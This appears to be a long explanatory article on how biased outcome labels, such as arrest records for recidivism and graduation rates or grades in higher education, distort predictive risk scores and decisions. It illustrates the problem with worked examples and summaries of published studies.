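For every offence, police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was White. The gap was small for murder and rape but large for robbery, where an incident with a White offender was almost twice as likely to lead to an arrest. If these rates held for all violent crimes, arrest records would understate violent offending by Black people relative to White people.

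The chance of arrest varied even more by type of offence than by race. Police made an arrest in about 70% of murders but only about a quarter of rapes. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a tool trained on arrests for violent crimes may underestimate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults, because sex offenders are less likely to be arrested.

These results seem to conflict with the victim survey, which implied nearly equal recording rates. This may be because the survey comparison covers everything from the crime to the arrest, while incident reports begin only after police learn of the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that crimes with Black victims are more likely to reach the police. Since most violent crime involves people of the same race, crimes by Black offenders may also be reported more often, which could offset a lower arrest rate after the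 report. This would explain the whole difference only if police learned of crimes by Black offenders about 27% more often than crimes by White offenders. The 16 states also differ from the country as a whole, so the two sources need not agree exactly.

### Memphis and Nashville

Most of the racial gap in arrest rates for simple assault came from differences between states. Arrest rates ranged from less than 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. When Fogliato and colleagues compared Black and White offenders in the same state, the average gap was 6 percentage points, less than half the gap in the combined data.

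Combining data from areas with different arrest rates can create a racial gap in arrests, as it did in Tennessee. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar within each area, but differed by 15 percentage points when the areas were combined.

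Suppose each area had 1,000 assaults, with exactly equal arrest rates for the two races.

| | Black offenders | Arrests of Black offenders | White offenders | Arrests of White offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis (26% arrested) | 890 | 231 | 110 | 29 |
| Nashville (54% arrested) | 570 | 308 | 430 | 232 |
| Both | 1,460 | 539 (37%) | 540 | 261 (48%) |

The combined rate is lower for Black offenders because a larger share of them were in Memphis, where police made arrests less often. Statisticians call this result Simpson's paradox. The real gap was larger than the 11 points in this example, partly because the two areas did not have equal numbers of assaults. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by White offenders.

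Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Police there made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% elsewhere in the state, and arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. South Carolina fit this pattern less well, because its cities and their surroundings had similar arrest rates and the racial gap was large in both. Across the states, police agencies with a higher share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates (correlation −0.29).

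Arrest records can misstate differences between groups across a state even if, within each city, offenders from every group are equally likely to be arrested. Someone who commits an assault in Memphis is about half as likely to be arrested for it as someone who does so in Nashville. A model trained on arrests from both cities would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending among groups that are more common in Memphis.

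### Why regression does not settle the matter

Researchers often try to isolate the role of race with regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Fogliato and colleagues fitted such a model for each offence, controlling for the ages and sexes of the people involved, whether they knew each other, whether weapons were present, the time and location, and features of the police agency.

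In the model, White robbery offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest than otherwise similar Black offenders. The difference in odds was only about 3 or 4% for the two kinds of assault, and the estimates for murder and rape did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Other factors mattered more. For example, robbers who were strangers to the victim had less than half the odds of arrest of robbers the victim knew.

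The researchers then tested whether these estimates were stable. A regression of this kind gives one estimate of the association between race and arrest, on the assumption that it is the same in all circumstances. If that were true, the estimate would stay about the same when the model gave more weight to some incidents than to others, but it did not. White offenders generally had higher odds of arrest when the victim was White, but the association weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. It also varied with the offender's age and the racial mix of offenders in the area.

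The models were therefore misspecified, meaning that their form did not match the patterns in the data. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that no single number can describe the effect of race on arrest, although many earlier studies used similar models to report one. Lantz and Wenger (2019) got opposite results from two comparisons. Across all incidents, police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black. But when Black and White people committed a crime together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender. The co-offenders shared the same place, victim and police force, so differences between incidents could not explain the second result.

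### Two explanations for the lower arrest rates

Fogliato and colleagues discuss two reasons why police agencies with more Black offenders might make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, especially less serious crimes. This would fit the small gaps for murder and rape, which police are under more pressure to solve. The agencies may also have too few officers, but this seems less likely because the number of officers per incident had almost no relationship to the share of offenders who were Black.

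The other explanation is that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. Officers often need a victim or witness to identify a suspect, and people may refuse because of past police misconduct or fear of retaliation. Incident reports contain little information about cooperation. The one relevant item, whether police closed a case because the victim would not cooperate, showed no racial difference.

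Low arrest rates could reflect the conduct of police, the choices of residents, or both. Police agencies may also keep different records. If one agency fails to report incidents that don't lead to an arrest, its arrest rate will look higher than it is. Laws also differ, and some places require an arrest when police respond to domestic violence. The data cannot show how much each of these factors contributes.

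### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports give only an upper limit on the recording rate. Police made an arrest in about half of the incidents in the 16 states, but victims or others report only about two in five violent crimes to police. If the same arrest rate held for all reported violence, about 20% of violent crimes would lead to an arrest.

The reports also contain mistakes. Victims may misidentify an offender, and police may arrest the wrong person. The data mostly count Hispanic people as White, so they don't compare Black people with non-Hispanic White people.

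The reports also have no code that identifies the same offender in different incidents. They can therefore be used to estimate the chance that a crime leads to an arrest, but not the chance that a person who reoffends is ever arrested. The accuracy of recidivism labels depends on the second probability, so Fogliato and colleagues argue that developers cannot use these data alone to correct the labels of a risk assessment instrument.

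### From arrest records to risk scores

In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) doubt that convictions are a safer measure than arrests, even though they require more evidence. About 90% of cases end in a plea bargain, and the offence in the bargain may have little to do with what the person did. Race may also affect the negotiation.

Prison records can show a wider racial gap than arrest records. Beck and Blumstein compared arrests in 2010 with state prison populations in 2011. Black people made up about 33% of drug arrestees but 48% of people in prison for drug offences. For murder, the shares were almost the same, at 49% and 48%. Differences in criminal history or in the seriousness of the offence may explain part of the drug gap. But a developer who changes the outcome label from arrest to imprisonment cannot assume that the new label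 is less biased.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence is that arrest data are distorted. Berk and Elzarka write that people commonly blame stop-and-frisk policing for inflated arrest counts in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, even when the scientific evidence is "at best equivocal." They accept that racial animus can play a role, often among individual officers. The evidence on violent crime supports their caution better than the Seattle findings do, since those showed a large difference between sellers and arrestees.

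In their data on 300,000 people in one large metropolitan area, 11% of Black people and 7% of White people had a new arrest for a violent crime after release. If the true reoffending rates were equal and no records were false, the recording rate would have to be 57% higher for Black reoffenders than for White reoffenders to produce this gap. Neither the national victim survey nor the 16-state study points to a difference that large in that direction, although neither covers this particular area.

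The direction of the bias therefore depends on the offence and the place. A tool trained on drug arrests in Seattle would probably have overstated the risk of Black people relative to White people. One trained on assault arrests across Tennessee would probably have understated it, because so many of the state's Black offenders were in Memphis. A label that counts any new arrest combines both errors, and the net bias depends on local policing and which crimes are most common in the data.

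Much less is known about how strongly these errors affect risk assessment tools. Neil and Zanger-Tishler's review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024), describes several ways biased arrest records could bias a risk score, but finds that few studies have tried to measure the effect. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) are among the few who have tried, using simulations of unrecorded crime.

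## What do graduation, time to degree and grades measure?

A graduation rate is the share of students who earn a degree from a particular institution within a set time. Time to degree is how long graduates took, and grades record how instructors judged students' work in the courses they chose. Colleges treat all three as measures of student success, and developers use them as labels for predictive models. Recidivism researchers broadly agree on what reoffending is but disagree about how much of it the records miss, while in education people also disagree about what they are trying to measure.

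### What "success" could mean

Most students go to college for a degree, but a student can achieve what they came for and leave without one. Someone at a community college (a US public college that mainly offers two-year degrees and shorter certificates) may only want to take two accounting courses for a job. Another student may plan to study there for a year to save money before moving to a university.

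Danish colleges receive roughly $21,000 to $46,000 for each student who graduates on time, according to *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025). This gives colleges a direct interest in how long their students take, though a student who needs an extra year may not mind much.

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, describe choosing a measure of success as a subjective judgement. A college may care mostly about academic results, community service or activities outside class, and the right measure also depends on its graduation rate and diversity goals. Kizilcec and Lee consider this choice especially influential because the measure becomes the label, which alone determines what an algorithm optimizes for.

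The same record can be an exact measure for one purpose and a biased proxy for another. If a finance office wants to forecast its income from on-time graduates, on-time graduation is the outcome it needs to predict, and only clerical errors can make the label wrong. If an admissions office wants to know which applicants would eventually earn a degree, on-time graduation is a proxy. It wrongly labels late graduates as non-graduates, and it is biased if late graduation is more common in one group than another.

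### The US federal graduation rate

The best-known graduation rate in the United States comes from the 1990 Student Right-to-Know Act, which requires colleges to publish the share of students who finish within 150% of the normal time (six years for a four-year bachelor's degree, three for a two-year associate degree). The rate covers only first-time, full-time students, who have not attended college before and take a full course load when they start.

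The rules for calculating graduation rates treat some common paths through college oddly. Students who switch from full time to part time stay in the calculation but get no extra time to finish, and students who start part time are never included. If a student transfers and graduates from another university, the first university counts them as a non-graduate, although it can report transfers separately. The second university leaves them out because they were not new to college when they arrived, so a transfer student can earn a bachelor's degree in four years without counting as a graduate in either university's rate.

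The first university labels the transfer student incorrectly, which is label bias if transfers are counted as failures more often in one group. The part-time student is a missing data problem, because the federal group includes only full-time students. A college that uses a model trained on that group to advise part-time students is assuming that they resemble full-time ones.

Since the 2015–16 school year, the US Department of Education has also collected results for part-time students and students who transfer in, following them for up to eight years. This fills much of the gap in coverage, but for students who leave, colleges report only whether they enrolled elsewhere, so a degree from another college still does not count.

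### How equally able groups get different rates

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 first-time, full-time students at the same university. The groups are equally able, and 800 students in each will eventually earn a bachelor's degree. Students in B have less money, so they more often work long hours, pause their studies to earn or look after relatives, or transfer to a cheaper university near home.

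| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate from the same university within four years | 560 | 320 |
| Graduate from the same university in year five or six | 160 | 180 |
| Graduate from the same university after year six | 30 | 140 |
| Transfer and graduate elsewhere | 50 | 160 |
| Never earn a degree | 200 | 200 |
| Four-year graduation rate | 56% | 32% |
| Six-year graduation rate | 72% | 50% |
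| Share who ever earn a degree | 80% | 80% |

In the earlier notation, the true rate *p* is 80% in both groups. The six-year recording rate *r* is 90% in A, where the university records 720 of 800 eventual graduates, and 62.5% in B, where it records 500 of 800. A model trained on this label would tend to predict lower chances of success for students in B than for students in A if its features included anything related to group membership, such as family income.

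The size of the gap depends on how graduation is defined. Suppose that everyone who transferred finished within six years of starting college, and everyone who finished late did so within eight. Counting degrees from other universities would raise the six-year rates to 77% and 66%, narrowing the gap from 22 points to 11. Following students for eight years without counting transfers would also leave a gap of 11 points, with rates of 75% and 64%. The university would have to do both to find that the groups were equally successful.

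Counting delays and transfers as failures is unlikely to explain all of the gaps in graduation rates. Long working hours can also cause students to learn less or drop out, so fewer of them succeed by any definition. Graduation records combine this real disadvantage with the miscounted delays and transfers. Researchers would have to follow students for longer and across institutions to separate the two.

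Time to degree is also flawed because it covers only people who graduate. If a college's slowest students drop out, its average time to degree falls and the college appears to have improved. The figure also depends on whether it counts calendar years or years of study. A student who attends for two years, works for three and returns for two has taken seven calendar years but only four years of study. If members of one group pause their studies more often than others, calendar time will make them look like slower learners even when they need the same number of terms.

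### What grades measure

Grades contain more detail than a yes-or-no graduation label and are available within months. But they depend on which courses a student takes and who marks the work, as well as on what the student has learned.

Courses differ in difficulty and in how generously instructors mark. Suppose that equally able students average 3.3 on a four-point scale in one department and 2.7 in another. If group A takes 80% of its courses in the first department and 20% in the second, and group B does the reverse, A's GPA will be 3.18 and B's 2.82. The groups do equally well within each department, and the gap appears only in the combined average, as it did with arrest rates in Memphis and Nashville.

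Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) looked for this effect in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, a study of Virginia's community colleges. They found that Black students were more likely to take courses in which White students had high success rates. This could mean that Black students chose easier courses, or courses that attracted stronger students. But the racial gap in success was about the same whether or not they compared students within the same course, so course choice probably explains little of the gap in Virginia.

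Comparisons within a course still cannot show whether instructors give the same mark for the same work. Kizilcec and Lee give three reasons why historically disadvantaged groups may have lower GPAs even if their members are just as successful in college: less access to learning resources, grader bias and stereotype threat. Stereotype threat is anxiety about confirming a negative belief about one's group, which can lower a person's test score.

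A student without access to textbooks or tutoring may learn less, so a low grade can accurately measure learning and still reflect an injustice. A student affected by stereotype threat may know more than the exam shows, even if the grader is fair. A prejudiced grader gives a low mark to work that deserves a higher one. If the intended outcome is what students know, only stereotype threat and prejudiced grading are sources of label bias, but if it is what students could achieve with equal support, unequal access to resources is one too.

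Developers often convert grades into a yes-or-no label, and the cut-off also matters. Bird and colleagues counted A, B and C as success and D, F and W (a withdrawal from the course) as failure. A D is a pass and earns credit, but some of the colleges' programmes don't accept it, and other institutions usually won't accept it for transfer. A student who withdraws because an employer changed their shifts gets the same label as one who failed the final exam. If one group has less predictable working hours, the label will partly measure how predictable students' hours are.

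### The labels in studies of prediction

In a 2018 survey of nearly 1,000 US colleges and universities, 89% said they had invested in prediction, according to *Inside the Black Box*, by Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024). Researchers have tested many such predictive models, but they define success in different ways.

| Students in the data | What counts as success | Who may succeed but count as a failure |
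|---|---|---|
| A national sample of US students who attended four-year colleges | A bachelor's degree within eight years of expected high school graduation | People who graduate later |
| Full-time students new to college at a US research university | Graduation within six years of enrolling at the university | People who graduate later or, probably, elsewhere |
| Students at Virginia's community colleges | A degree or certificate from one of those colleges within six years | People who transfer and graduate elsewhere |
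| Students admitted to Danish higher education | Completing the programme that admitted them | People who switch programmes and graduate |
| Students at a public college in Ontario, Canada | Completing a programme within the allowed period | People who transfer or finish late |

The national sample has the broadest definition of success. Gándara and colleagues used a US government survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002 and recorded each person's highest qualification, wherever they earned it. A student who transferred and graduated therefore counts as a success. But the eight years begin at the end of high school, so a student who worked for three years before college had only five years to finish.

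The Virginia label is narrower because it counts only a credential from a Virginia community college as success. Bird and colleagues had national records of degrees from other institutions and used some of this information as predictors, but they did not count those degrees as success. A student who moves to a university after a year and earns a bachelor's degree is therefore labeled a failure. This could affect many students, since transfer is one of the main purposes of a community college. It could also bias comparisons between groups if some groups transfer before earning a credential more often than others.

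Nielsen and colleagues give two reasons for using programme completion as the outcome in Denmark. Completion is a goal of the institutions, whose funding partly depends on it, and Danish students have less reason to drop out because they pay no tuition and generally receive state support while they study. Free tuition and state support make the label more credible than it would be in a country where many students leave for lack of money. But Danish applicants choose a specific subject at a specific institution, so a student who leaves economics and graduates in law has not completed the programme that admitted them. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that students can also find value in studies they don't finish, and that the right outcome depends on whose interests one considers.

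The Ontario label combines even more situations. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used the college's definition, which counts withdrawal, academic failure and transfer as the same unsuccessful outcome. They object that this treats students who ran out of money, chose the wrong programme or moved to another institution as if they had all failed for the same reason. They call the label "an institutional artifact" and note that every fairness figure they report depends on it.

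The Ontario college had run support programmes for years, but McConvey and colleagues did not know which students had received help. Some labels may therefore reflect the intervention effect described earlier, even if the college recorded every completion correctly.

### Accuracy against the label

Most of these studies measure how accurately a model predicts the recorded outcome and whether it is equally accurate for different groups. Neither test can reveal measurement bias. In the worked example, a model that perfectly predicted who would ever earn a degree would appear to make 80 mistakes about group A and 300 about group B if researchers checked it against the six-year record. They might conclude that the model was biased in favour of B, even though the mistakes were in the record.

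Gándara and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 27 features, including grades, family background and characteristics of the student's high school. Their predictions were correct about 77% of the time on average. The table shows the errors of the random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

| | Graduates whom the model predicted would fail | Non-graduates whom the model predicted would succeed |
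|---|---|---|
| Black students | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic students | 21% | 28% |
| White students | 12% | 65% |
| Asian students | 6% | 73% |

The model thus wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students recorded as graduates, and wrongly predicted success more often for White and Asian students recorded as non-graduates. These are real differences in how well it predicts whether a student will earn a degree within eight years of high school. But the data count a student who graduated nine years after high school as a non-graduate, so a correct prediction that this student would eventually graduate appears in the table as an error. The study cannot show how common such cases are or whether they differ by race.

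Gándara and colleagues also tried four statistical methods for making the model fairer, and none eliminated the gaps. All four use the degree record as the true outcome, so even a method that worked perfectly would only have equalized errors in predicting that record.

Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker found smaller gaps in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, which studied 14,706 students at a single university in the southern United States. Of these students, 46% graduated within six years. All five models were more likely to wrongly predict graduation for White students, by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Training separate models for each racial group and for men and women brought no meaningful improvement. This suggests that the features relate to the label in similar ways across groups, but it doesn't show whether the label means the same thing in each group.

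Studies that use similar models can find bias in opposite directions. In Virginia, 79.8% of White students' course enrolments and 69.4% of Black students' ended in a grade of C or better. Bird and colleagues trained a model on about 4.4 million earlier enrolments to predict this outcome. Among the 30% of enrolments with the lowest predicted scores, where a college might offer extra help, White students earned a C or better in 53.8% and Black students in 47.2%, so the model overestimated Black students' chances relative to White students'.

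This is compatible with the finding that models underestimate Black graduates, because the two studies measured different things. Gándara and colleagues measured how many of the students who graduated had been predicted to fail, while Bird and colleagues measured how many of the students with low scores succeeded. If a group has a lower recorded success rate, a larger share of its successful members tends to fall below any cut-off, even when a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in every group. Bird and colleagues found that their own model also appeared to underestimate Black students when they measured it as Gándara's team did.

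If the grades are accurate, the Virginia result affects which students get help. For a college that helps the students in the lowest tenth of scores, Bird and colleagues estimated that equalizing the success rates of the Black and White students selected would raise the number of Black students helped by 23%. But if grades understated Black students' success, some of the apparent gap would be false. Assuming no failures were recorded as successes, equal true success rates could produce the gap between 53.8% and 47.2% if Black students' successes were 12% less likely to be recorded than White students'. There is no direct evidence of an error that large, but the model's accuracy does not rule it out.

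Bird and colleagues came closer than most to testing the label. They considered whether "success" might mean something different for Black and White students because the two groups choose different courses and programmes. (They call this a form of the selective labels problem, a term most researchers use only for missing outcomes.) They built separate models for the five most popular courses and the five most popular programmes, but the bias was generally no smaller, so they concluded that differences in course and programme choice did not explain it.

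Bird and colleagues found more support for an explanation based on the predictors. Black students were more likely to be in their first term, when the college has no earlier grades to use, and the bias among first-term students was more than twice as large as among returning students. Better data about new students could therefore help. These tests address course choice and missing information, but not whether instructors grade fairly or whether students who transfer go on to graduate. Bird and colleagues write that they observe the actual outcome, "not just a proxy." That is true if a college wants to predict its own grades and credentials, but not if it wants to predict what students learn or whether they will ever earn a degree.

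In the Danish study, Nielsen and colleagues checked their predictions against a second outcome. They trained models on applicants from 2006 to 2016 and tested them on applicants from 2017. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen student who completed the programme than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Ranking students by high school GPA and programme achieved up to 64.6%, compared with 68.5% for a simple model using more detailed grades and 69.6% for the most complex model using the same kind of information.

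The models' predictions had correlations of 0.37 to 0.42 with students' university grades, slightly higher than the 0.34 for the baseline based on GPA. This is some evidence that the models capture more than persistence in one programme, but a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in grades unexplained, and grades may share some biases with completion. If students with little money work long hours, and therefore earn lower grades and leave more often, the two measures will correlate without showing which students were most able.

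The label also affects the study's estimate of the value of algorithmic admissions. Denmark recently decided to cut university places by 10%. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that choosing whom to reject with the simple model, instead of the current rankings, would raise government revenue by $86 million a year because more of the remaining students would graduate. They assume that the policy would not change how students switch between programmes. If many of the applicants rejected by the model would have left one programme and graduated from another, the gain would be smaller.

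In Ontario, McConvey and colleagues asked what a college can do about a predictive system it has bought but cannot change. They could not test the vendor's model, so they built a replica using the same type of algorithm and 15 years of the college's records. Among students who finished on time, the replica at its normal settings flagged 8% of domestic students and 2% of international students. Among those who did not finish on time, it missed 44% of domestic students and 56% of international students. If domestic students are more likely to transfer, part of this difference reflects the college's decision to count transfer as a failure.

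McConvey and colleagues then applied six methods that adjust a model's predictions to make them fairer. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of them increased the share of international students predicted to succeed, which was already higher than the share of other students, because the researchers' versions assumed the smaller group was disadvantaged. Even if one of the methods had equalized every error rate, a student who transferred and graduated would still have counted as unsuccessful.

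Perdomo and colleagues, cited by McConvey and colleagues, found that in Wisconsin's public schools, models based on community information, without explicitly using race or gender, performed as well as models based on individual students. Hutt and colleagues (2019) predicted on-time graduation from college applications. This is a strict label, since a student who needs one extra term counts as a failure. Neither the Wisconsin result nor accurate predictions of on-time graduation would show that the recorded outcome means the same thing for every group.

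### The same score can deny a place or bring help

The harm from a biased label depends on how the university uses the predictions. In the worked example, the record understates success in group B. If the university uses the predictions for admissions, it will reject applicants from B who would have earned a degree. If it uses them to choose whom to tutor, it will offer more help to B, including to some students who don't need it.

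Gándara and colleagues describe the same reversal. A model that wrongly predicts failure for Black and Hispanic students could lead a college to reject them, and they cite a warning from Hutt and colleagues against using such models in admissions. In a support programme, the same error could direct more resources to those students. When a model recommends courses, a low score could lead a capable student to take an easier subject, and the student and the college might both miss the mistake.

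Researchers disagree about how much harm unnecessary support does. Anderson and colleagues argue that a student who is on track but gets a low score will probably hear from an adviser more often, which does little harm. They worry more about a struggling student with a high score, who may get no help. McConvey and colleagues reply, in effect, that advisers have limited time, so each unnecessary meeting can displace a student who needs one. Being flagged as at risk can also carry stigma. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) add that colleges may overlook White and Asian students at risk of failing if a model is too optimistic about them.

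A label that overstates a group's success has the opposite effects. McConvey and colleagues describe an imaginary international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language. The model gives him a high score because international students at the college have usually finished on time, so no adviser contacts him. The same score would have helped him in an admissions decision.

The bias found in Virginia can also either harm or benefit Black students within a single college, depending on how the college uses the scores. At the low end, the model overestimates Black students' success relative to White students', so some Black students who need help do not get it. Bird and colleagues found a similar gap at the high end of their model for predicting degrees. If a college used that model to select students for an honours programme or extra financial aid, Black students would benefit,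 because they would be selected with lower actual completion rates than White students with the same scores.

A college that offers tutoring wants to find students who would benefit from it, but some of the students most likely to leave may have problems that tutoring cannot solve. McConvey and colleagues cite critics who argue that the chance of dropping out is not a reliable proxy for needing help. An admissions office does not have this problem, though it must predict the success of people the college has never taught. Even a perfectly accurate graduation record might therefore suit admissions better than support programmes.

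### A dataset with two labels for each student

Researchers could measure label bias directly if they had both a biased label and a trustworthy one for the same people. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents a dataset with both. Earlier researchers had mostly simulated the biased labels, and Lenders and Calders doubted that simulations would reflect how people judge one another.

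Researchers started with an existing dataset about secondary school students that included their free time, study habits, alcohol use and exam results. They treated passing or failing the exam as the fair label, on the grounds that every student had a chance to show what they could do. For the biased label, they gave people limited information about each student and used their predictions of the student's grade.

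Lenders and Calders expected the participants to underrate male students because of stereotypes that boys are lazier and less mature at school. After a preliminary study found this bias, they collected a prediction for every student. *ProbLog4Fairness* explains that they also primed the participants, giving them cues intended to influence their judgement. The size of the bias therefore reflects the experiment and is not an estimate of how often teachers underrate boys. The participants also predicted grades from a description, whereas a teacher marks a student's actual work.

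With both labels, a researcher can calculate the error rates that are usually unknown. Among students who passed the exam, *r* is the share whom participants expected to pass. Among students who failed, *f* is the share whom participants expected to pass. These rates show how the human labels differ from the exam results, and comparing them for boys and girls shows whether the errors differ by sex. In arrest data, the same calculation would require a list of everyone who had reoffended.

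The estimates are still uncertain because only 82 boys and 67 girls failed, out of 856 students in the dataset. With groups this small, an estimate of *f* could be off by as much as 11 or 12 percentage points in either direction by chance, so the data give a more reliable picture of how often participants underrated students who passed.

The exam is also an imperfect measure, because students may have had unequal teaching and an exam on one day can understate what someone knows. *ProbLog4Fairness* sets aside such historical differences and treats the exam results as unbiased. The comparison therefore measures bias relative to the exam. The exam is a reasonable standard for whether a student would pass it, but a weaker one for ability.

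The dataset also lets researchers see what happens when they test a model against the wrong label. *ProbLog4Fairness* compared several ways of training on the participants' biased predictions, including a correction method that used known error rates. The standard fairness methods appeared to perform better when scored against the biased predictions than against the exam results. Someone with only the biased labels would have seen the better scores and had no way to check them.

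## How does a biased label change scores and decisions?

A biased label lowers the scores of the group with the lower recording rate, as in the worked example. A court or college that applies one cutoff to all scores then holds the groups to different standards. Biased records can also affect a score through a person's criminal history. The bias can grow if police use predictions to decide where to patrol.

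### One cutoff, two standards

Let *p* now stand for one person's true chance of reoffending, and *r* for the recording rate in that person's group. To appear in the record, the person must reoffend and be arrested for it. If nobody gets a false record, a perfect model of the record therefore predicts:

score = *p* × *r*

A court that acts on scores of *c* or more is therefore acting on true risks of *c* ÷ *r* or more. With the worked example's recording rates of 60% in group A and 30% in group B, a score cutoff of 24% corresponds to a true risk of 40% in A (0.24 ÷ 0.6) and 80% in B (0.24 ÷ 0.3). A person in B with a true risk of 75% would score 22.5% and fall below the cutoff, even though a person in A with a true risk of 45% would score 27% and exceed it.

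To see the effect on decisions, suppose half the people in each group of 1,000 have a true risk of 60% and the other half 20%. Each group still has 400 reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of people with a true risk of 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Score of people with a true risk of 20% | 12% | 6% |
| People flagged at a cutoff of 24% | 500 | 0 |
| People flagged who would not reoffend | 200 | 0 |
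| Reoffenders not flagged | 100 | 400 |

If the court detains everyone the tool flags, it will detain 200 people in group A who would not have reoffended and release all 400 reoffenders in group B. The scores still rank people correctly within each group, so the mistakes come from comparing people across groups.

A biased score changes a decision only if the error moves someone across the cutoff. With a cutoff of 15%, the court in this example would flag the higher-risk half of each group, as it would with accurate scores. Real risks vary more smoothly, so almost any cutoff will have some people near it.

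False records also shift the effective cutoff. If a fraction *f* of non-reoffenders have a false record, the cutoff on true risk becomes (*c* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*). If 10% of the non-reoffenders in A had a false record, a score of 24% would correspond to a true risk of only 28%.

When records track success, a low recording rate raises the standard a person must meet to be selected. In the earlier graduation example, the recording rates were 90% for the first group and 62.5% for the second. A university that admitted applicants with a predicted graduation rate of at least 60% would in effect require a true graduation chance of at least 67% from the first group and 96% from the second.

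### When the model cannot see the group

Developers often leave race out of a model, sometimes because the law forbids its use. This solves the problem only if the remaining features carry no information about group membership or recording rates. In that case, the model would learn the average recording rate of 45%, and a score of 24% would mean a true risk of 53% for everyone.

Suppose instead that the model's inputs include which side of a city each person lives on. In A, 80% of people live in the north and 20% in the south, and the reverse is true in B. Most people in the north are therefore in A, and the average recording rate there is 54%, compared with 36% in the south. A cutoff of 24% now corresponds to a true risk of 44% in the north and 67% in the south.

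People with a true risk of 60% score 32% if they live in the north and 22% if they live in the south. The model flags only those in the north, 400 of whom are in A and 100 in B. This gap is smaller than 500 to 0, but people in A are still four times as likely to be flagged. Equally risky people within each group also now get different scores depending on where they live.

Leaving out race helps even less if the recording rate depends on the place itself, as it did in Memphis and Nashville. A model given each person's city would learn that difference without any information about race.

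### Biased arrests as predictors

Most risk assessment instruments also use criminal history as a predictor, so past enforcement affects the score directly. For example, the Public Safety Assessment uses a public formula to score a person's risk of a new arrest. It gives 2 points for being 22 or younger and up to 11 more for pending charges, earlier convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration, then converts the total into a score from 1 to 6.

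Two 30-year-olds who have committed the same minor drug offence can get different scores. If police catch only one of them, and that person is convicted of a misdemeanor and sentenced to jail, that person gets 3 points and a score of 3. The other has no record and gets a score of 1.

Correcting the label would not remove this difference. In the running example, suppose that the higher-risk half of each group has offended before, and that police recorded those earlier offences at the same unequal rates. Then 300 people in A and 150 in B have a criminal record. A model whose only input is whether a person has a record will predict a 30% chance of rearrest for people with a record and a 15% chance for people without one. A cutoff of 24% flags all 450 people with a record, twice as many from A as from B.

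With perfectly accurate labels, the predictions would rise to 60% and 34%. Any cutoff between the two would still flag the same 300 people in A and 150 in B, because the model could not identify the people whose earlier offences went unrecorded.

### A simulation with records from Harris County

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much differences in arrest rates affect the scores of real risk assessment instruments. They reconstructed individual criminal histories from Harris County, Texas, court records for 1992 to 2012, which identify each person across cases. They then calculated four scores for 10,000 people: the Public Safety Assessment's scores for a new arrest and a new violent arrest, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, and the third version of OGRS, the British reconviction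 scale.

They first matched Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. Black people scored higher on average, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each instrument's scoring range.

Comparing people with equal numbers of arrests makes the tools look almost neutral, but it assumes that those people have committed equal numbers of offences. Suppose police make an arrest for 20% of one group's offences and 10% of another's. A person with two arrests has committed about 10 offences if they are in the first group and about 20 if they are in the second. A fairer comparison would match people who had committed the same number of offences. With 10 offences each, a person in the first group would have about two arrests and a person in the second about one.

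Nobody has a list of the missing offences, so Zilka and colleagues simulated them:

1. They estimated arrest rates by age, sex and race from two national surveys. A survey of drug use supplied the rates for drug offences and driving under the influence, and the National Crime Victimization Survey supplied those for property, violent and sexual offences.
2. They divided each group's recorded arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offences. For example, 100 arrests at a rate of 5% imply 2,000 offences.
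3. They subtracted the arrests to find the number of unrecorded offences, and assigned these at random to people in the data. People with more arrests for a type of offence had a higher chance of receiving further offences of that type.
4. They matched people again, this time on recorded and simulated offences together.

The resulting data are semi-synthetic because the arrests are real but the other offences are simulated. The two comparisons covered different sets of people, but the instruments' scores did not change because they depend only on the real records.

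| Instrument | Black–White gap when matched on arrests | Black–White gap when matched on all offences, including simulated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| OGRS, version 3 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

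The paper's abstract gives the range in the last column as 4.5 to 11.0 points. A gap of 7.1 points is about a third of a level on the Public Safety Assessment's six-level scale. An average difference of that size would leave many people at the same level and move others up by one or more.

Drug and drink-driving offences probably explain why the gap grew more for the general arrest score than for the violent one. In the survey data, Black men were more likely than White men to be arrested for these offences. The gap also grew more for men than for women. For the general arrest score, it grew by 8.3 points among men under 30 and by 1.7 points among women under 30, although the estimate for young women was too imprecise to rule out no increase.

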